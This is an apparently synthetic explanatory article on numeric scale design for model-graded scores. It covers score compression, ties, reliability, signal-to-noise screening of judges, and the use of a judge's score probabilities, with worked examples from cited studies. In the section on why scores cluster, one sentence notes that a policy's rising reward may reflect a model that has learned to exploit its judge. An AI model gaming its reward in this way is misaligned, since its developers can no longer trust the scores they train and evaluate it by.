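# Numeric scale design for model-graded scores

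## What is a model-graded score, and what does choosing its scale involve?

A model-graded score is a number that a language model assigns to a text according to grading instructions. The grading model is usually called the judge, and the text is most often another model's response to a prompt. Developers use these scores when no program can check the answer, as with medical advice, essays or summaries. The score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring outputs more often. Developers can also use it to decide which texts enter a dataset, or which of several drafts a user sees.

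Choosing a scale means deciding which numbers the judge may use. Published prompts use scales of 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or a list of yes/no verdicts that a program adds up. Two responses of different quality may get different numbers on one scale and the same number on another, and the training algorithm or filter receives only the number.

### One grading call

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) describes every grading step in a setup that trains a small model to answer medical and science questions. The judge receives the question, the response and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The instructions ask for one overall rating from 1 to 5 and label the points very poor, poor, neutral, good and excellent. The judge must reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a single field for the rating and no explanation.

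A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities at the position of the rating form the score distribution. Suppose the judge assigns 0.10 to "3", 0.60 to "4", 0.25 to "5" and the remaining 0.05 to tokens that are not ratings. Liu and colleagues take the five most likely tokens, drop any that are not digits and rescale the rest to sum to one, which here gives about 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26. The integer score is the digit the judge writes, most likely 4. The expected score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, here 4.16. If the judge's provider does not return probabilities, the program uses the written digit instead.

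Parsing, the step that extracts the number from the judge's reply, is usually trivial. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the judge puts a score from 0 to 10 between a pair of tags, and a program reads it. But the parser can change scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judges mark Brazilian school-leaving essays on five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Some judges wrote 100, which is not a valid mark. The parser moved invalid marks to the nearest valid one and rounded midpoints down, so 100, halfway between 80 and 120, became 80.

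The next step is to rescale the score. Liu and colleagues divide by the top of the scale, so a 4 becomes 0.8 and a 1, the lowest score, becomes 0.2. The common alternative subtracts the lowest score and divides by the width of the range, so a 4 becomes 0.75 and a 1 becomes 0. Neither method changes the order of the responses or creates ties. The choice between them matters when a fixed threshold is applied, because a cutoff of 0.8 keeps the 4 under the first method and discards it under the second.

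The rescaled score then serves as the reward in training. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the algorithm compares each response's reward with those of seven other responses to the same prompt. One run needs 6,400 graded responses, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, grades for about a dollar. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using scores to filter items for a benchmark. Requiring the first answer to have the full score of 10 left 2,432 items, and also requiring a second answer to score below 3 left 1,566. Requiring an intermediate answer as well left 1,061.

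### Four decisions inside one instruction

Asking a judge model for "a score from 1 to 10" involves four choices. The range is the lowest and highest score allowed. Granularity is the number of distinct scores the judge may give. Anchors are descriptions or worked examples of what a given score means. The last choice is how to turn the judge's distribution over possible scores into one number, such as by taking the integer it writes or the expected score.

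Range and granularity usually increase together, but they can be set separately. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked humans and models to grade the same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and allowed fractions on all three, so that only the range changed. The Brazilian essay marks combine a wide range with coarse granularity, since totals run from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 40 and can take only 26 values. Judges may also use far fewer values than the prompt permits. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different scores.

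A scale can have more points without having more anchors. For their ten-point runs, Liu and colleagues kept the same five labels and assigned each to two points, so 7 and 8 both mean "good". The judge has twice as many numbers to choose from but no guidance on choosing within a pair.

The text around a scale can matter a great deal even when the numbers stay the same. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two judge prompts that both ask for an integer from 1 to 10. One describes only the end points, as very poor and excellent. The other describes no points but includes a rubric written for the question being graded. They trained a model on each reward and tested both on 1,000 held-out medical conversations. The model trained with the plain prompt scored 23.9%, and the one trained with the rubric scored 35.9%. Range and granularity cannot explain any of this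 difference, because both prompts use the same scale. A rubric is not quite an anchor, since it lists what to look for without describing a 6. Part of the gain also seems to come from the reference answers the rubrics were based on, because a model trained with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%.

The rule for extracting the number constrains the other choices. Liu and colleagues use a five-point scale when they read probabilities because their method inspects a single token position and "10" does not fit in one token. Their listed settings use ten points for runs with written integers. They report that switching from integers to probabilities raised the trained model's score from 0.295 to 0.364. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the extraction rule alone, because the number of points on the scale and the weight given to each of the two judges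 may also have changed.

### Three routes to a single number

The simplest design uses one criterion and one scale. For example, a judge might grade only the safety of a recommended dose from 1 to 5. If the scale is then converted linearly to run from 0 to 1, a 4 becomes 0.75.

A judge can also read a whole rubric and give one overall grade from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The judge weights the criteria itself, and those weights aren't visible.

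The remaining route asks for a yes or no on every criterion and leaves the arithmetic to a program. Gunjal and colleagues divide the weights of the satisfied criteria by the sum of all weights:

reward = (sum of weights of satisfied criteria) / (sum of all weights)

One of their medical examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria (apply the dosing formula and recommend about 150 mEq), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. They weight these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and reword the pitfall so that avoiding it earns credit. The weights of the seven criteria total 5.3. A response that does everything except state the recommended dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. That is higher than the 3.9/5.3, or 0.74, earned by a response that states the dose but omits two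 important criteria, the calculation steps and the reason for a partial correction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, meaning that easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

Summing also sets the granularity of the scale indirectly, through the number of criteria and their weights. Seven yes/no criteria allow eight scores with equal weights and 34 with the weights above, more than three times as many as a 1–10 grade. Some ties remain, and they can be odd. For example, meeting one important criterion (0.7) and one optional criterion (0.3) earns as much as meeting one essential criterion (1.0).

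Variants of the sum change which responses tie. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives penalties negative weights, divides by the positive weights only and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so every response whose penalties outweigh its merits scores 0. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) have the judge answer each criterion with a single True or False token. The probability of "True" can then replace the verdict, which could give finer scores. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), however, confident judges produce probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the sum behaves much like the yes/no version.

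Gunjal and colleagues got the best results in their experiments with an overall grade from 1 to 10. They describe fixed weights as brittle but easier to interpret.

### What the score is for, and how to measure it

Some uses, such as a pass mark or a filter that keeps everything rated 8 or more, need the score to match human ratings in absolute value. Others, such as keeping the best tenth of a dataset, need only the right order across a collection. Best-of-n selection, which samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the top-scoring one, needs the right order among those responses, as does training that compares responses to the same prompt. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction between order and level for human raters. They need to agree on the order of faces to pick the highest-rated ones, and must also agree on the level of the scores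 to pick all faces above a preset score.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. Adding a constant to every score in one set doesn't change it. Sunkavalli compared twelve judges with human marks on 977 of the Brazilian essays and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. The judges look similar by this measure, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, so a student could pass with one judge and fail with another.

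The intraclass correlation (ICC) can detect such offsets. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it in general terms as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted variance. The variance of interest comes from real differences between the items. In the absolute-agreement version, which Li and colleagues use, a constant offset between raters counts as unwanted. For n items and k raters the formula is:

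ICC = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSR − MSE))

Here MSI measures variation between items, MSR variation between raters, and MSE whatever is left over.

If humans rate three responses 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is exactly 1. For the ICC, MSI is 2, MSR is 1.5 and MSE is 0, so the ICC is 2 / (2 + (2/3) × 1.5), or 0.67. If the responses are more spread out, so that humans give 1, 3 and 5 and the judge gives 2, 4 and 6, the ICC rises to 0.89, because the same one-point offset is smaller relative to the differences between the responses. The consistency version of the ICC ignores constant offsets and equals 1 in both cases. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both versions when raters differ in level.

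An ICC therefore depends on the items as well as the judge. On the 0–5 scale, Li and colleagues found that the average gap between human and model scores was about a tenth of the range on each of two benchmarks, but the ICC was 0.905 for rating sentence similarity and 0.582 for rating summaries. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so the exact ICCs are uncertain, but the difference between them is large. Other agreement measures are also stricter than correlation. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce.

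A judge's scores can correlate well with reference scores overall but poorly among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between GPT-5's scores and reference scores across all responses, but only 0.27 after removing each prompt's average. Roughly three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to a single prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of four responses achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

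Ties caused much of the trouble. The tie rate, the share of compared pairs in which both responses get the same score, was 66.5% for similar candidates. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) computes pairwise accuracy by giving a judge one point for scoring the better response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. If a judge's tie rate is t and it is right on a share a of the pairs it separates, its accuracy is (1 − t) × a + t/2. A judge that ties 60% of pairs and is right on 90% of the rest therefore has an accuracy of 66%. *Ties Matter* (2023) instead proposes giving a tie full credit when humans also rate the two texts equal and no credit otherwise. The half-point rule suits data in which every pair has a known winner.

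Re-scoring noise is the variance in scores when the same judge grades the same response repeatedly. Reliability is the share of score variance that comes from stable differences between responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each grading 50 times with two small OpenAI models and attributed 44.7% of the variance to noise, which puts reliability at about 55%. The older model, GPT-4o-mini, was noisier than GPT-4.1-mini.

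Other setups give much more consistent scores. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), judges graded one criterion per call, and agreement between repeated gradings by the same judge had a kappa of 0.886 or higher. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had a Gemini model mark 435 geometry exams four times on 28 yes/no criteria, worth 40 points in total. Across the four runs, half the students always got the same total, and 94.7% always got the same pass/fail result. Narrow criteria may explain the consistency, but these studies differ in their models, tasks and statistics.

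Low noise does not make a score correct. A judge that gave every response a 7 would have no re-scoring noise and a tie rate of 100%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has each judge grade every response three times from 0 to 100, and separately reports how often the three scores are identical and how well they match human ratings. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate.

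## Why do scores cluster in one part of the scale, and how is the loss measured?

Judges rarely spread scores evenly over the range the prompt allows. Score compression occurs when most scores fall in a small part of that range. It does the most damage when it causes responses of different quality to receive the same score.

### Where the scores pile up

Many judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges grade a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but even the rejected ones averaged between 7 and 8 when Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 graded them. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama3 70B agreed with GPT-4's preferences on 92.6% of pairs if ties count as correct and on 50.1% if they don't,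 so it gave tied scores to 42.5% of the pairs. Tie rates across the twelve judges ranged from that 42.5% to 69.0%.

Scores from newer judges also cluster. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 0 to 5. Converted to a 100-point scale, the average score was 97.4. An average that high limits the spread, because scores from 0 to 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m). A mean of 0.974 therefore limits the standard deviation to 0.16.

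Different judges can produce very different score distributions for the same material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a 2026 paper on research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores for candidate solutions over much of a 1–10 scale. The scores from two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10, more strongly for the larger model.

Crowding in the middle is harder to establish. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier reports that judges avoid extreme ratings. Sunkavalli found that judges of the Brazilian essays averaged 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Errors in the human marks could explain part of this apparent compression. The lowest-marked essays include some that received too low a mark by chance, and even a judge with no compression would tend to mark those higher.

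To remove this effect, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorted the essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. All eleven judges showed compression on two of the sets. The third set showed none, and on the fourth, a long narrative task, the typical judge exaggerated the differences between essays.

Some judges give one or two scores more often than others. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some judges tend to give a 4. Reordering the rubric or relabelling the scores left the distribution much the same for most judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could use half-point steps to grade Thai bar-exam essays, but all 15 of its cross-graded scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses,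 so the clustering affected its scores and not its reading of the essays.

Scores can also cluster near both ends of the scale. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash grade 2,046 descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings from 0 to 10. The model gave 274 a 0 and 731 a 9, together 49% of the scores.

### Four proposed causes

Girrbach and colleagues argue that scores cluster because judges are generous: most responses look strong when there is no reference answer to compare them against. They did not test this explanation, but generosity can cause clustering when a scale has a maximum. If a judge adds two points to every score on a scale that stops at 10, responses worth 8, 9 and 10 all receive a 10. On an unlimited scale, the added points would leave the differences between responses intact.

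Many judges are harsh, so generosity is not a general explanation for the clustering. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations with ratings from workers who had experience in the relevant occupation. On average, 29 of the configurations scored below the workers, and Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.23 points lower on a scale of 1 to 9. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges also scored the Brazilian essays lower than the human graders did. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 graded the same solutions, so the contrast between them shows that something about the judge matters, but it doesn't identify what.

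Vague criteria may also cause clustering, but the evidence is only indirect. Kim and colleagues changed only the numbers on the scale, keeping the responses, criteria and judge fixed. On tasks that require judgement, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Li and colleagues likewise found that a judge's scores agreed less across scales on open-ended tasks. Unclear criteria may let incidental features of the prompt determine the score, but neither experiment varied the clarity of the criteria or measured whether clearer criteria reduce clustering. The pattern also has exceptions. Scores on Arena-Hard moved less often than scores on competition mathematics, possibly because the Arena-Hard scores were already close to the maximum.

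Sometimes scores cluster because the responses are similar in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately paired good responses, and the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A sound judge should give high, close scores in that case.

Yu tested whether responses with tied scores were truly alike by having the same judge compare them directly. In the landing test, half the pairs that either tied or separated by score were ties, but only 2.7% were ties when the judge ranked the same descriptions. The ranking prompt allowed ties, so true likeness cannot explain most of the score ties. But direct comparison can also create false differences, and the extra distinctions are useful only if they are correct more often than chance. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* picked winners between responses whose average scores differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points, and on average 13.6% of repeated verdicts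 went against the majority.

The last proposed cause is that the policy (the model in training) has improved so much that most of its responses earn nearly full marks. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on language models that the information company Thomson Reuters trained for legal and other professional work, shows average rewards rising in this way. For the smaller model, the general legal reward rose from about 0.87 to 0.94, which, by the variance limit above, lowered the largest possible standard deviation from 0.34 to 0.24. This is consistent with the explanation but does not test it, since the average can also rise because the model has learned to exploit the judge. A test would regrade responses from late in training with a stricter rubric and check whether the scores again correctly separate better responses from worse ones.

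### What ties cost

Suppose a judge gives integer scores from 1 to 5, with shares of 2%, 8%, 20%, 55% and 15%. The chance that two randomly drawn responses both receive a 4 is 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.3025. Adding the same product for every score gives the tie rate:

0.02² + 0.08² + 0.20² + 0.55² + 0.15² = 0.3718

About 37% of pairs tie. If one response in every pair is truly better and a tie earns half a point, the judge's pairwise accuracy can be at most 0.628 + 0.186, or about 81%, even when it orders all the remaining pairs correctly.

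Only part of that loss comes from crowding. A judge that used the five scores equally often would still tie 20% of pairs and could reach at most 90%. So ten of the roughly nineteen percentage points lost come from having only five scores, and the other nine from using them unevenly. The reciprocal of the tie rate is another measure of the loss. Here it is 1/0.3718, or about 2.7, so the judge ties as often as one that spreads its grades evenly over 2.7 scores.

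Responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other more than random pairs do, so their scores can tie much more often. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts ties within each group of responses to one prompt. If six of eight responses receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 53.6%. The paper separately counts groups in which every response gets the same reward, which give this kind of training no signal.

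Leaving ties out of the accuracy figure can make a nearly useless judge look accurate. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, Llama-3.3-70B gave almost constant scores, so it assigned different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had rated differently. It ordered 63.1% of that small subset correctly. When each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy across all the pairs is 50.7%, barely better than chance.

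### Why stretching the scale afterwards does not help

Applying a formula to the finished scores can't separate tied responses, because equal inputs give equal outputs. For the five-point judge, replacing each score with the midpoint of its percentile band turns the scores 1 to 5 into 1, 6, 20, 57.5 and 92.5. These cover most of a 100-point scale, but every response that had a 4 now has a 57.5, and 37% of pairs still tie.

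Compressing scores into a narrow range need not lose information if it creates no ties. Suppose a judge converts quality q, measured from 0 to 10, into a score of 7 + q/10 and keeps all the decimals. Every score lies between 7 and 8, but the order is preserved, and subtracting 7 and multiplying by 10 restores the original values. As a practical example, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 gradings per solution from the GPT-OSS judges and found that changing the prompt shifted the scores but left the rankings very similar, with rank correlations above 0.9.

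Rounding compressed scores can erase the order between responses. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) models this effect by mapping true scores from 1 to 10 proportionally onto a narrower output range. If the outputs run from 7 to 9, a true difference of one point becomes a difference of 2/9. Two responses must then differ by 4.5 true points to guarantee different scores when the judge uses whole numbers, or by 0.45 when it uses steps of 0.1.

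Compression can change which responses pass a fixed cutoff, even when it preserves their ranking. Lyu and Thompson found that GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores were less spread out and lay close to the pass mark of 7. It passed 78.4% of responses, while the workers passed 61.1%. Stretching or recalibrating the scores can help with such errors, but breaking ties requires more information from the judge, such as its score distribution. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that two responses can have the same most probable score but different expected scores.

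### The LunarLander judging test

Yu's experiment shows how much information about order numeric scores can lose. In LunarLander, a simulated task, a program controls a spacecraft's engines and tries to land it gently on a pad. Yu took 279 checkpoints, each a moment when several landings from the same starting state were in progress, and described in text how each landing went from then on. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10. They also ranked all the descriptions at each checkpoint and compared some of them in pairs. Yu checked the resulting order of 6,792 pairs against the simulator's reward, giving half a point for a tie. The direct comparisons covered 823 of these pairs.

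| Judge | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy from rankings | Accuracy from direct comparisons | Pairs tied by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.652 | 47% |
| Flash | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.660 | 50% |

The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points better at ranking and 1.8 points worse at scoring. Both differences are small, but their 95% intervals exclude zero.

Yu attributes the stronger judge's weak scoring to its habit of giving 0s and 9s, but the tie rates support only part of that explanation. Rankings from Flash, the stronger judge, correctly ordered about 66% of the pairs they separated. If they had tied half the pairs, as its scores did, their accuracy would have been about 0.58. Ties therefore explain roughly three quarters of the drop from 0.657 with rankings to 0.553 with scores. They explain much less of the difference between Flash and Flash-Lite, whose tie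 rates were similar. Among the pairs their scores separated, Flash ordered about 61% correctly and Flash-Lite about 63%, a difference that ties cannot explain.

When ranking, unlike when scoring, the judge can see the other descriptions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the 0–10 scale from the effect of comparison. The accuracy figures probably understate how well both judges did. The simulator withholds its landing bonus if the engines are still firing slightly when time runs out, even if the craft is standing motionless on both legs, and the judges' instructions didn't mention this. Both judges ranked a pair correctly essentially every time when one landing ended in a crash, but every method was close to chance when the real difference was very small.

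### Separating real differences from noise

A tie rate treats every difference in score as meaningful, but some differences would vanish or reverse if the judge graded again. Reliability measures how much of the variation is stable. For the average of k gradings of each response by the same judge, it is:

reliability = between-response variance / (between-response variance + re-scoring noise / k)

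Averaging k gradings divides the noise variance by k and doesn't change the stable differences. A single grading by the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had a reliability of about 0.55. Averaging two gradings raises that to 0.71, four to 0.83 and ten to 0.93. *RAR^2* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated yes/no verdicts on rubric criteria.

Compression lowers reliability unless the noise shrinks in proportion to the differences between responses. Suppose the between-response variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, so reliability is 0.80. Halving the differences between responses cuts the between-response variance to 0.25. If the noise stays the same, reliability falls to 0.50, and the developer needs to average four gradings per response to get back to 0.80.

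The choice of responses also affects measured reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used responses of similar quality, which lowers the between-response variance and so makes the judges look less reliable than they would on a more varied set.

High reliability can also reflect a judge's stable biases. Sunkavalli split the variance of the Brazilian essay scores into three components. Differences between essays that all the judges shared accounted for 14,552, individual judges' consistent tendencies to score particular essays or topics higher or lower accounted for 3,716, and re-scoring noise accounted for 1,877. Reliability counts the first two components as signal, so for a typical judge these figures imply a reliability of 0.91 from one grading and 0.97 from three.

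But regrading with the same judge never removes that judge's individual preferences. With severity excluded, the shared differences make up 72% of the variance in a single grading by one judge and 77% in the average of three gradings by that judge. Using one grading from each of three judges raises the share to 89%. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the noise was avoidable because it came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

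### Screening a judge before training

Chen and colleagues use a version of this calculation to screen judges before using them as rewards. They collect several responses to each prompt in a fixed set and have the judge grade every response several times under identical settings. The re-scoring noise is the variance among repeated grades of the same response, averaged over all responses.

They then draw one of the grades at random for each response and calculate the expected variance among responses to the same prompt. Training grades each response only once, so using the average of the repeated grades would hide noise that the training algorithm will face. The variance of these single grades contains both real differences and noise. Subtracting the noise leaves the signal, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

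SNR² = (variance of single grades within a prompt / re-scoring noise) − 1

If the variance within prompts is 0.010 and the noise variance is 0.004, SNR² is 1.5 and the SNR is about 1.2. The reliability of a single grading is SNR² / (1 + SNR²), here 0.60. A judge that assigns scores at random still produces a spread of rewards, but its SNR is zero on average. Because the calculation uses only differences within a prompt, a judge cannot raise its SNR by scoring easy prompts higher than hard ones.

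The screen has no fixed numerical cutoff. Chen and colleagues reject setups in which noise dominates, and they note that an SNR near 1 means signal and noise are similar in size, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.50. They used SNR to choose judge models, prompts, the amount of reasoning and the number of criteria per call. They report that it helped predict which rewards would improve during training, but they call it an imperfect diagnostic and don't quantify how well it predicted them.

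Based on these results, they use small judges for simple checks, and stronger ones when better prompts and rubrics don't make the scores reliable enough. They also limit the number of related checks per call, because large batches can make the grading ambiguous.

A judge that consistently prefers longer answers would pass the screen, so Chen and colleagues also compare scores with subject experts' preferences. The SNR also misses some harmful compression. A judge that always gives seven of eight responses a 4 and the other a 5 has no re-scoring noise and an infinite SNR, but 21 of the 28 pairs tie.

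## Should the score be the number the judge writes or the average over its score probabilities?

A judge can write 4 for seven of eight responses and still assign each of the seven a different probability of a 3 or a 5. The expected score, which averages over the score probabilities, preserves some of the information that the integer score discards. In experiments, the expected score is better for ranking responses, mainly because it breaks ties, but it helps much less with matching the absolute values of human ratings.

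### The formula and its origin

Because some probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, the formula divides by the total for the allowed scores:

expected score = sum of (score × its probability) / sum of the probabilities

Suppose a judge assigns one response a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. Both have an integer score of 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

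Using the expected score can also reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose a judge assigns one response 55% probability of a 4 and 45% of a 1, and assigns another 100% probability of a 3. The first response ranks higher by integer score (4 to 3) but lower by expected score (2.65 to 3). Averaging loses information too, since a certain 3 and an even split between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3.

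When the judge answers "yes" or "no", scored as 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the written verdict as a one-bit version of that probability that creates many ties and preserves little of the ranking.

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed averaging over a language-model judge's score probabilities. They had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated the scores, and that judges usually wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. They tested the average on SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Averaging raised the rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so they estimated the probabilities from 20 sampled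 scores, which limited the average to steps of 0.05.

GPT-4 did worse with averaging on another measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau (0.418 against 0.446). Liu, Iter and colleagues attribute this to ties. A common version of tau can fall when a judge breaks ties, even if it breaks most of them correctly. If a judge separates 50 of 100 pairs that humans have ordered, gets 45 of those 50 right and ties the rest, tau is 0.57. If it then breaks the 50 ties and gets 30 right, tau falls to 0.50 because the formula's allowance for ties no longer applies. But accuracy, with each tie counted as half a point, rises from 70% to 75%.

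The original formula leaves out the division. *TrustJudge* points out that the probabilities may then not sum to one. In the grading call described at the start, where 5% of the probability went to other tokens, leaving out the division gives 3.95 instead of 4.16. The missing share differs from one response to the next, so this penalises some responses for reasons unrelated to quality.

### The broadest direct comparison

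Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges on a scale of 1 to 9. One of the small models, Prometheus-2-7B, had been trained specifically for grading. They used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They also used 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human voters were unanimous. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions.

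Averaging over the judge's probabilities beat taking the most probable answer in 92 of 120 cases. Each judge graded responses one at a time, graded two in the same prompt, and named the better of two, each with and without writing an explanation first. Across all judges, this made 24 setups, each tested on the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench.

Only 40 of the 120 cases involve grading one response at a time. The expected score did better in 33 of them, including 19 of the 20 where the judge wrote no explanation. Written reasoning tends to concentrate the probabilities on one score. The table gives percent accuracy for the 20 cases without explanations, with the RewardBench categories averaged.

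| Judge | RewardBench, integer score | RewardBench, expected score | MT-Bench, integer score | MT-Bench, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Averaging helped most on the reasoning category, where it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 81.9%. But when GPT-4o judged both responses in one prompt, averaging added at most 0.8 points to its overall RewardBench accuracy.

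Averaging also estimated better how close a comparison was. Wang and colleagues turned each pair of scores into a preference between 0 and 1 and compared it with the average human vote on all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those where voters disagreed. Averaging reduced GPT-4o's mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. Integer scores can only predict a win, a loss or a tie, so they do badly when voters lean slightly one way.

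### Ties explain most of the gap

On RewardBench, GPT-4o's integer scores tied 17% of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's tied 35%. The expected scores ordered 72% and 69% of those tied pairs correctly. Since a tie earns half a point, the gain from breaking ties is:

gain = tie rate × (accuracy on the tied pairs − 50%)

This gives 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points of total improvement for GPT-4o, and 6.7 of the 7.1 points for Llama. On the pairs that the integer scores did separate, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points. Averaging can reverse the order of a pair, as shown above, but in these tests the reversals made almost no difference to accuracy.

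A fractional difference in expected score is evidence, but weaker than a difference of a whole point. In the same results, GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 88% implies that it was right on about 91% of the pairs with different integer scores, compared with 72% of the pairs with equal ones.

Girrbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with different judges. They broke integer ties at random, and expected scores did as well as ten-point integer scores or up to 5 percentage points better. When they instead correlated ratings of single responses with human ratings, ten-point integers did about as well as expected scores, and both reached nearly 0.6 for the strongest judges. This would make sense if the benefit comes from breaking ties, because a tie between two responses has little effect on a correlation across a whole dataset.

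Prometheus failed entirely in one averaging setup because it didn't follow the prompts. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the opening words of the judge's reply, so that the score came next.

### Other ways to use the distribution

Wang and colleagues also tried several alternatives to the plain average:

- The rounded mean is the expected score rounded to the nearest whole number. It turns 4.4 and 3.6 back into a tie at 4.
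- The median is the score at which the cumulative probability, counting up from the bottom, reaches one half. It is also 4 for both responses.
- The first percentile is the lowest score at which the cumulative probability reaches 1%, so it grades a response by its near-worst case. It gives 4 and 3.
- The risk-averse mean lowers the expected score when the judge sees a real chance of a much lower grade.
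- The probability of superiority imagines drawing one score from each response's distribution. It takes the chance that the first response scores higher and subtracts the chance that it scores lower.

The amount that the risk-averse mean subtracts is called the lower semi-deviation:

lower semi-deviation = square root of the sum of [probability × (expected score − score)²], counting only scores below the expected score

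If the judge splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5, the expected score is 4 and the semi-deviation is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. Subtracting the semi-deviation gives a risk-averse mean of 3.29, compared with 4 if the judge puts all its probability on 4.

| Method | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
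| Rounded mean | 85.2 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| First percentile | 84.3 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| Expected score | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 81.4 |

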